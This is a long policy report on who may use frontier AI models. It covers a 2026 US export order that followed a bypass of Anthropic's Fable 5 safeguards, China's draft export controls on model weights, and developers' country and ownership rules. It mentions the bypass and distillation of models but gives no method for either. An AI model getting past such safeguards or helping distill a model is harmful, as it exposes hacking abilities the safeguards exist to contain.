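| 26 to 30 June | None | More than 100 listed US companies and agencies, with their foreign staff |
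| From 1 July | The public, where Anthropic sells | Approved US organisations, with talks under way about other partners |

### How voluntary is the review?

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the June executive order was the current framework for new models and that he expected more rules. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that BIS could restrict a model's distribution if its developer stayed outside the order's process, and that companies now knew this. The order is not binding, but a developer that ignores it risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

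In June an administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not exceed Mythos's capability level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). No one specified how to measure that level, so a developer with a strong new model would have to ask officials whether the model exceeded it.

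On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, the companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and, according to NDTV Profit, not legally enforceable. Its commitments cover how the companies govern themselves and don't specify which customers or countries they may serve.

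### Who may use Mythos-class models now

Anyone in a country that Anthropic serves can use Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, is available only to a short list of users. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the US organisations that the government had approved. Although it no longer needed a licence, it was still "coordinating" with the government over the other American and international partners in Glasswing and seeking the government's agreement before adding anyone.

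The June order did not exempt close allies. It treated citizens and agencies of the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, like any other foreigners. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but the order's restrictions applied to it three days after launch. According to Bove, the annex to the second letter listed only US-based companies and federal agencies.

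By November the allies' position still looked unsettled. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, said that the administration should not have withheld Mythos from Five Eyes partners and that Australia should get priority access to top American models, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. The report describes Mythos as heavily restricted, available to financial institutions, large technology companies and cloud providers. It also says that the ban eased after "a couple of months", but the order lasted eighteen days, though foreign organisations may have waited longer for Mythos than for Fable.

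Trahan's call for priority access suggests that Five Eyes agencies had no guaranteed place on the list, though Anthropic or the government could have given some of them access to the model without announcing it. David Wroe, who works on AI security at Good Ancestors, welcomed her remarks but said he understood why American companies and officials are careful, given how powerful the tools are becoming.

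### Is an answer from a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

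The second power is tied to particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to the whole world. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but find no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever the country or purpose. The government could answer that a control limited to a few countries would be easy to evade, because an account opened in Toronto may belong to someone in Beijing. That practical concern does not show that the regulation permits a worldwide order.

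The emerging-technology power has no such list of countries, but the statute sets out an interagency and public-notice process for using it. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick in a letter whether his department had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

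Kessler told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none. He said is-informed letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications go through. This explains the use of a letter but does not settle the members' question about the procedure for the other power that Lutnick had cited.

It is also unclear what exactly the government was controlling. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter identified no such item for the Anthropic models. BIS's only earlier control in this area covered model weights, and the weights of the Anthropic models never left the company's possession.

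An export, including a deemed export, occurs only when controlled technology reaches someone. Fable 5 customers typed questions and received text. The essay in Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. It cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release.

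BIS's advice to cloud companies supported the same conclusion. The 2009 opinion was the first of three, and all three were still on its website in June 2026. In the passage WilmerHale quotes, BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The comparison with a chatbot is imperfect, because someone who rents computing capacity runs their own program, while a Fable 5 customer uses Anthropic's. But Mayer Brown read the three opinions as also covering remote use of software, provided that no technology or source code is transferred, which describes Fable 5 well.

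The government has two ways around this. One relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing this. A Harvard Law Review essay expects the Commerce Department to argue that a customer who can distill a model has in effect received the technology. The essay replies that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations still do not count showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export.

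That reply is persuasive about the text of the regulations but less so about the danger, since distillation may well be a cheaper way to copy a capability than reconstructing source code. However, Lutnick cited the risk of use by military intelligence, so if the government relied on distillation in court, it would be defending the order on a different ground.

The other way is to treat each answer, rather than the model, as the export. Just Security's contributors tested this theory with questions about weapons, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised it for the Anthropic order. It avoids the difficulty about release, because the customer plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter named the models and no particular kind of answer, and it restricted answers to questions nobody had yet asked.

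The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, and weakest for its customers abroad. Those employees had little to do with the public dispute, but they do receive the technology, and Harvard Law Review accepts that access to weights is probably a release. Yet Anthropic's foreign employees were among the first people Lutnick exempted, for Mythos 5, on 26 June.

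Other statutes do not solve the problem. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already reach some cloud services, but they rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which forbids controls on "informational materials". That category arguably includes a model's answers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, argued this when it sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of what Legion wanted a judge to stop.

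Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power now, as does WilmerHale in its analysis of the chip rule. BIS could also publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items, with technical thresholds that every developer could check. That would make the policy more predictable, but it would leave open whether answering a question counts as exporting a model. The question does not arise under BIS's November rule on remote access to chips, because that rule attaches its conditions to hardware outside the United States.

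### The government's case and the replies

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account on the weekend after the shutdown. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way through Fable 5's safeguards. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after he refused. Senior officials told Politico that the order was a last resort, Nolan reports.

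According to the White House, officials had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the customer was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without being threatened. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had used the bypass Amazon found, but could not determine what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

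The security argument does not depend on those reports. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so anyone who could remove them entirely would have access to those abilities. Anthropic also acknowledges that perfect resistance to bypasses is probably impossible and that someone will probably find a general bypass eventually.

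Anthropic replied that this bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. After two weeks of further tests, it reported that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If so, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not keep China's military from finding the weaknesses Amazon had found with the model.

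Still, those tests covered only what Amazon obtained, while the government feared what the next person might obtain. The best evidence on whether one failure makes a worse one likely comes from people who tried to break the safeguards. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When members pressed him on who did the evaluation, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public has only Anthropic's account of the centre's view, but that view fits poorly with an emergency order.

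Restricting only foreigners also fit the danger poorly. The bypass worked as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy, but the order left the American free to use the model. Sacks's account shows that the administration wanted the model repaired or withdrawn. It used export law, which reaches only foreigners, and got a full withdrawal because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones.

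Security professionals objected for a different reason, writing in an open letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". More than 80 of them had signed it by 15 June, and more than 125 by the next day, when Fortune (2026) reported on it. The signatories included Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook; Vinh Nguyen, who had worked on AI at the National Security Agency; and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Finding a weakness takes the same skills whether the aim is to attack a system or repair it, so a shutdown stops both, while attackers with other tools carry on.

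The second letter partly met this objection, because organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back first, but those organisations were all American. A hospital in Manchester, for example, got Fable 5 back on 1 July, with a classifier that refused more requests than before.

Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that the security rationale deserves a fair hearing, but argue that the order taught foreign customers to distrust American models. They also argue that it locked most engineers at American laboratories out of their own flagship models, because as much as 70 per cent of the technical staff at the leading laboratories is foreign-born. The second argument overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover, and Lutnick sent it to only one company.

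Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the June order. In February 2026 Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon also moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that one court later blocked a key designation and another upheld a second. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the June order. Dean Ball, who worked briefly in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether he was looking at "lawfare" against one company or extreme hawkishness on national security. The request to OpenAI two weeks after the order is some evidence against a grudge, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, although OpenAI received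 a request and Anthropic an order.

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release, but it wants Congress to create that power, with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone. Private letters are faster, however. The government issued its order about a day after Jassy's call, and a public rule would have taken far longer. When a Republican member asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

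## How does China control foreign models at home and its own models abroad?

China's regulators decide which chatbots the public may use, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could not simply start selling to the Chinese public even if the United States dropped all its restrictions. Since October 2026, the regulators have also begun to control which Chinese models leave the country.

### Foreign models in China

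The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in 2023. They cover any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is based. The CAC can have foreign services blocked if they do not comply.

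A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. In practice this covers any general-purpose chatbot. The developer sends its assessment to a provincial office, and the central office reviews it before the service launches. A company that only connects its app to a model already on the CAC's list goes through a simpler registration.

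Much of the assessment concerns the model's answers. Under technical guidance from February 2024, a developer had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from incitement to subvert the state to copyright infringement. Staff then checked the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and 90 per cent had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones. A national standard with much the same approach replaced the guidance in November 2025.

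An American developer could train a separate version to pass, but it would have to build the Chinese government's political limits into the model and let the regulator check the result. The guidance also required any company building a public service on someone else's model to choose one on the CAC's list, so a Shanghai start-up could not lawfully sell the public an app that ran on GPT. In 2025, Apple, which connects its phones to ChatGPT elsewhere, chose Alibaba as a partner for its AI features in China.

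By the end of 2025 the CAC had listed several hundred services, but not ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. China's internet filter blocks all three, and their developers do not offer them in mainland China. OpenAI began cutting off API traffic from there in July 2024. No leading American developer is known to have applied for a listing, so it is unclear whether the CAC would refuse one that met its requirements. American developers would still have to meet those requirements if American law and company policy changed.

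The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that use a model internally without offering it to the public. A Chinese carmaker whose engineers write code with an American model does not break these rules, though it is still subject to the internet filter, China's limits on sending data abroad and the model developer's terms of use.

### Announcement No. 48

In July 2026 the press reported that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to Chinese models. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the Commerce Ministry, ByteDance, Alibaba and Zhipu did not immediately comment. However, Xi Jinping called for open source, collaboration and sharing in his speech at the opening of the 2026 World AI Conference.

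On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes additions to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export a prohibited technology and need a licence to export a restricted one, according to the Shanghai government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). They can freely export technology outside the catalogue but must register the contract.

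The ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power, and took comments until 15 November. Six of the AI entries would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The prohibited entries include AI that writes malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, and high-performance agents used in defence or core government systems. The restricted entries include AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, the ability that worried Washington in Anthropic's Mythos.

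Those bans and licence requirements are not yet in force, but a registration requirement is. Since 16 October, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies has had to register with the Commerce Ministry first, even if the export was already under way. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad or passes into foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example.

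Registration is not a licence, so until the final catalogue appears, a company could apparently still export a technology that the ministries plan to prohibit, if it registered first and no existing rule forbade the export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that no earlier revision of the catalogue came with interim registration, and infers that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

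In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities forced the companies to undo the deal after a security review. ChinaTalk reads the new foreign-control trigger as a way to bring such sales under export control even if the company has moved its headquarters abroad.

### Which models would need a licence?

The draft would restrict the core technology of the strongest large models. That includes the weights, key checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for making training and use more efficient. According to ChinaTalk, a model is covered if it meets any one of these tests:

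- Its training took at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the American AI Diffusion Rule.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability has reached a "globally leading level" (能力达到全球领先水平). A note defines this as a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations by mainstream Chinese or foreign testing organisations or large industry platforms. The ranking may be for overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide call volume, safety, training efficiency or something else.

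The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", which would make the restriction much narrower. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, working from the Chinese text, treat training data as a separate ground for control. On their reading, a 2-trillion-parameter model needs a licence regardless of its training data, and a small model trained on important data may need one too.

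China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The draft would exempt a model if the important data in its training set are lawfully public, or if they make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the set and the developer meets further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing them. For "core data", a more sensitive category, the draft would ban export outright.

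No released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October. The largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25, according to Epoch AI's estimates, so a developer would need five times as much computing to reach that threshold. Few Chinese developers publish enough information to check this. For example, China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Huawei chips, but calculating the number of operations also requires the training time.

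Size is easier to check. The figures below come from *70天超10款模型* (2026), a list of recent releases by the Chinese technology site IT之家, and from unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Meets the size test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | Yes |
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | 1.6 trillion | No |
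| Hy3 | Tencent | 295 billion | No |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | 285 billion | No |

ChinaTalk adds Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and another version of Qwen3.8 to the models above the line. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) have models near or above 1 trillion parameters, and their next models could cross it.

The test counts all of a model's parameters, including any that are idle during a request. Many Chinese developers use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the model is active at a time. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or 3 per cent. Because this design saves computing, a Chinese model can reach the 2 trillion parameter threshold while staying far below 10^26 operations. A developer can also keep a model just under the threshold.

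The ranking test would cover models that meet neither numerical test. In June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 tied for a place in the world's top three on one index and ranked first among available models in a blind coding comparison, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸AI模型獲評世界第1 並列美巨頭衝擊矽谷*. Zhipu had no model above 2 trillion parameters. Another evaluation, conducted in Chinese, placed DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro close together around fifth, according to 快科技's *最新AI評測出爐*. It covered only 21 models, so nearly half made the top ten.

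By late November the result of the same test was less certain. On Artificial Analysis's widely used index, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, with models from nearly every leading Western developer in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Moonshot would probably be in a top ten of developers, but Kimi might miss a top ten of models if each American company had several entries. The published definition does not specify a ranking or how to count entries. It could still cover a weaker model with high call volume, and Chinese models already draw most of the traffic on OpenRouter.

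### Which kinds of access count as export?

The Commerce Ministry answered this in a question-and-answer statement, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). What matters, it said, is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to a place outside it. For a restricted model, the answers would be as follows once the catalogue is final:

| How a foreign customer gets the model | Treatment |
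|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Not an export of the model |
| Lightweight version on the customer's device | Not an export of the model |
| Copy on the Chinese developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Copy on the customer's own servers abroad | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| Newly published open weights | Export, with an automatic licence available |
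| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

China's draft controls model weights but leaves the use of models alone, nearly the reverse of the June order to Anthropic, which restricted use. An Indian bank could keep sending questions to Alibaba's newest model without a licence. If the bank wanted a private copy on its own servers, Alibaba would have to apply for a licence, unless it had published the weights. Businesses that run Chinese models themselves therefore have more at stake than API customers. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) expects uncertainty over future releases for Indian companies that use DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models.

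The ministry also promised more help with technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025. Membership might therefore affect how easily a country's companies can obtain the weights of Chinese models.

### Would posting weights need permission?

Under the draft, a developer would formally need a licence to publish a restricted model's weights for the first time, because publication moves them abroad, but the licence would be automatic. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an English account in the state-run Global Times, says such exports can "proceed upon registration". The Chinese statement is slightly weaker, saying the measures would "basically" achieve this. The ministry excluded technology that is already public through open release or academic papers, which protects anyone using Kimi K3, since Moonshot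 has published its weights.

Automatic licensing would cover restricted technologies but not prohibited ones, such as models trained on core data.

The draft requires no licence until the final catalogue appears, but developers might have to register. Posting weights under an open licence lets people abroad use them, which resembles the activity that would require a licence, but it involves no contract or particular recipient. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suspects refers to open release. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, treats the range of activities that companies must register as unsettled. A cautious developer with a new 2-trillion-parameter model would register before uploading it to Hugging Face, the American site where many developers share weights. It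 is less clear what a developer should do if it posts only to a Chinese site that foreigners can also reach.

The Commerce Ministry has treated publication more harshly before. In October 2025, it introduced penalties for disclosing controlled rare-earth technology to the public without permission, unless the technology was already public (商务部, 2025). A month later, it suspended the rule for a year. The rule was part of the controls on dual-use items, while the technology catalogue rests on different laws, so the rule's penalties do not apply to AI weights. But the comparison suggests that the ministries deliberately offered open-source developers an easy route.

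### Safety or industrial advantage?

The ministry says the changes are meant to stop AI from being misused or escaping human control. Its spokesperson warned that non-state actors or malicious entities could use AI to attack infrastructure and government systems, and said the changes did not target any country. The entries on malicious code and vulnerability discovery fit that explanation well.

The tests for large models fit the aim of preventing misuse less well. A model can be among the ten most used in the world, or the ten cheapest to train, without being dangerous, and the draft would also cover training methods that reveal little about how to misuse a model. These provisions look more like protection for valuable technology. ChinaTalk lists the controls on frontier models, chip design and computing clusters among those aimed mainly at protecting intellectual property. Ryan Etzcorn,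 a senior director at the consultancy Ankura China Advisors, told The Straits Times that Beijing was targeting industries in which China "holds a growing edge".

Beijing has used the catalogue as leverage before, adding algorithms to it in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. But the draft exempts API access and offers automatic licences for open release, so Beijing is probably not trying to withhold its best models. For now, the draft lets Beijing monitor what is leaving the country, and Beijing could tighten control later by withdrawing the exemption and automatic licences.

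The catalogue was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). New Chinese controls took effect on 18 November, but they covered drones, tunnelling machines and dredgers. The draft of the catalogue's previous revision came out on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and the ministries issued the final version on 15 July. At the same pace, the AI entries would take effect in late April 2027.

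Weights that are already public are set to be exempt from the controls, so developers have a reason to publish large models before the controls take effect. The size test will matter more with each generation of models. In September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, and exporting the weights of any of them would require a licence.

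## Which customers and countries do developers turn away or favour?

American and Chinese law leave developers considerable freedom to choose their customers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic refuse to sell in some countries where no law forbids it. OpenAI and Anthropic also give selected organisations access to abilities withheld from the public.

### Country lists

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each allow people to use their models only in the countries and territories on a published list. OpenAI lists 188 for its API, Google lists 230 for its Gemini API, and Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* lists 177 for its Claude chatbot.

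These totals are hard to compare because Google counts territories such as Antarctica and the uninhabited Heard Island, while Anthropic counts Herzegovina twice, once with Bosnia and once on its own. OpenAI's list covers 185 of the 193 UN members, Google's 184 and Anthropic's 172.

| UN members missing from at least one list | OpenAI API, June 2026 | Gemini API, June 2026 | Claude, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
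| Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Venezuela | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen | Open | Open | Closed |
| Total closed | 8 | 9 | 21 |

All three lists also leave out Hong Kong and Macau. A company may keep different lists for different products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, for example, includes Aruba and Bermuda, which its API list omits, and Anthropic has a separate list for its API.

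The API terms published by DeepSeek (2025) name no countries and do not promise that the service will be available in any particular place. They make customers "solely responsible" for obeying export-control and sanctions laws, and require them to guarantee that nobody will use the service in a country under comprehensive sanctions. The terms do not specify whose sanctions count. Iran is under a comprehensive American embargo but not a Chinese one, and Chinese law governs the contract, so it is unclear whether the clause bars use in Iran.

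Mistral, the leading French developer, is more specific about the law. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*, an archived copy from September 2026, quotes a clause requiring customers to obey trade laws "including those of the European Union, the United States, and Singapore". Customers must still work out which countries those laws rule out. A software company in Minsk can see at once that OpenAI will not serve it, but it might need a lawyer to find out whether it may use Mistral.

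### Which exclusions does the law require?

The American companies don't give reasons in their lists for leaving a country out, but US sanctions explain a few of the gaps. American companies generally need the Treasury's permission to do business with anyone in Cuba, Iran or North Korea. They also generally need it for Crimea and the Russian-occupied parts of Donetsk and Luhansk, which is probably why OpenAI supports Ukraine only "with certain exceptions".

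All three companies also exclude Russia, Belarus, Syria and China, partly or wholly by choice. American sanctions on Russia and Belarus are heavy, but they do not ban all trade. The United States ended its general sanctions programme on Syria in 2025, though it kept some export controls. No sanctions programme covers China as a whole, and BIS has never published a rule against ordinary API sales there. China's own rules on public chatbots do not cover companies that use a model internally.

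OpenAI, Google or both sell in each of the remaining fourteen countries on Anthropic's excluded list. All three companies operate under the same American law, so a flat legal ban cannot be the reason Anthropic excludes those countries.

Anthropic gives only general reasons, "legal, regulatory, and security risks". Expected revenue does not seem to be the main reason, because the company serves Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, but not Ethiopia, with more than 120 million. Most of the fourteen are under a US arms embargo, but so are Iraq and Lebanon, where Anthropic does sell. One possible reason is the cost of screening customers, since sanctions in a country at war often name militias, officials and companies that a seller has to keep out. OpenAI and Google evidently accept that cost in most of these places.

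A country may also lack access because a company has not got round to launching there. In 2023 Anthropic offered Claude in 95 countries but not in Canada, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries but still no Canada*. Google's chatbot was not available there either, though ChatGPT was.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Restricting sales by country does little to stop multinational companies. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that companies from China and other countries where it does not sell were still getting its models, for example through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 it therefore barred any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a jurisdiction where Anthropic does not sell, wherever the organisation operates. The ban includes organisations that are more than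 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those jurisdictions.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a subsidiary abroad would find it hard to resist its parent. The subsidiary could use Claude to build applications that end up serving the Chinese military. It could also train a competing model on Claude's answers, which would help Chinese firms compete with "trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries. This last reason is commercial as well as strategic, since Anthropic would face that competition.

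The announcement gave no figure for lost sales. Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

The 50 per cent test can be hard to apply when ownership runs through several companies. Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore company, which owns 60 per cent of a firm in Jakarta. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shenzhen company 36 per cent of the Jakarta firm, which is below the threshold. But the Shenzhen company controls the Jakarta firm through the Singapore company, and Anthropic's wording about control suggests that it would refuse the Jakarta firm. The same wording might also cover a 50–50 joint venture, which the percentage alone would not exclude.

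The rule covers some firms that seem to have little to do with its purpose. Geely, a carmaker based in Hangzhou, owns most of Sweden's Volvo Cars, so read literally, the rule bars Volvo. The rule also applies to owners from every closed country, although Anthropic's reasons concern authoritarian governments that might use its models against the United States. If Ethiopia is also missing from Anthropic's list for business customers, the rule bars an Ethiopian company's branch in Nairobi.

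The rule is narrow in other respects. If an individual in Shanghai owns a company in Dubai, the owner is not a "company headquartered" in China, so Anthropic would have to rely on the broader wording about control to refuse the Dubai company. The rule also doesn't depend on employees' nationality. A Chinese engineer at a German firm in Munich may use Claude, whereas the export order of June 2026 would have stopped her.

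Anthropic's announcement based its case on what Chinese-owned firms could do and gave no example of one that had done it. Its later complaints of distillation by Chinese laboratories support its worry about rival AI developers more than its worry about carmakers. But Anthropic cannot inspect what each subsidiary passes to its parent, and a rule based on ownership is much easier to apply than one based on conduct. The rule also shuts out firms that have done nothing wrong. They can buy from other developers, such as DeepSeek, whose terms even allow customers to train other models on its answers.

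### How providers check customers

A provider has to infer a customer's location from indirect signs. OpenAI checks where a connection comes from and which country issued the payment method, and warns that it will block customers who use a payment method from an unsupported country. Anthropic requires users of its chatbot to be physically in a supported place and to have a phone number from one, according to *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*.

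Location checks can lock out people who are entitled to use a model. Someone who goes online in an unsupported country and then returns home may still get an error from OpenAI until they clear their browser's stored data. A student who moves from Moscow to Berlin is in a supported country but cannot pay with their Russian bank card.

The same checks let through people they are meant to stop. Someone working for an employer in an excluded country can use a connection, phone number and card from a permitted one. Before 2024, OpenAI's enforcement was loose even for places plainly off its list. As okhodjaev points out, the company's crackdown that year on traffic from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea enforced existing exclusions and did not remove any country from the list.

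Ownership is harder to check than location because providers cannot infer it from a customer's internet connection. A provider can ask the customer or consult company registers, but many registers do not list a company's ultimate owners, and a company may change hands after it signs up. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it would verify ownership. Providers can feasibly check large customers one by one, but they cannot investigate the shareholders of every small business that opens an account with a card.

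Nationality is even harder to check, as Anthropic found in June 2026. A provider could ask for passports, but it would hold identity documents for millions of people, and a passport does not show the holder's employer.

### Buying through a reseller

Many business customers never sign a contract with the developer. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude directly but also through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When a customer buys through a cloud company, that company has the billing records and the customer relationship, and the developer may know much less about who the customer is. The developer's rules on customers' country and ownership work only if the reseller applies them too.

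Developers therefore write their restrictions into resellers' contracts. JetBrains, a Czech company that makes programming tools, tells users that it limits its AI service to a list of countries "due to the restrictions imposed by the providers". The list includes Afghanistan, which is on OpenAI's API list but not Google's, so a reseller's list need not match every large developer's. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* forbid customers who get a model from a partner to use it in ways that break sanctions or export-control law.

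A separate sales channel can also widen access. In its list of the 230 places where the Gemini API is available, Google suggests that people elsewhere try the version on its cloud service, Vertex AI. Google does not promise that Vertex AI will accept them, but the list may understate where customers can get Gemini because it covers only the API.

In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities. They would also have had to report transactions in which a foreign person could train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The comment period closed that April, and okhodjaev found no final rule more than two years later. Until there is one, developers must rely mainly on contracts to control their resellers.

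### Project Glasswing

In a trusted-access programme, a developer offers a model only to a few chosen customers, whereas it would usually sell to everyone except a few it excludes.

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose the members itself and let them use the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to organisations that work on open-source security.

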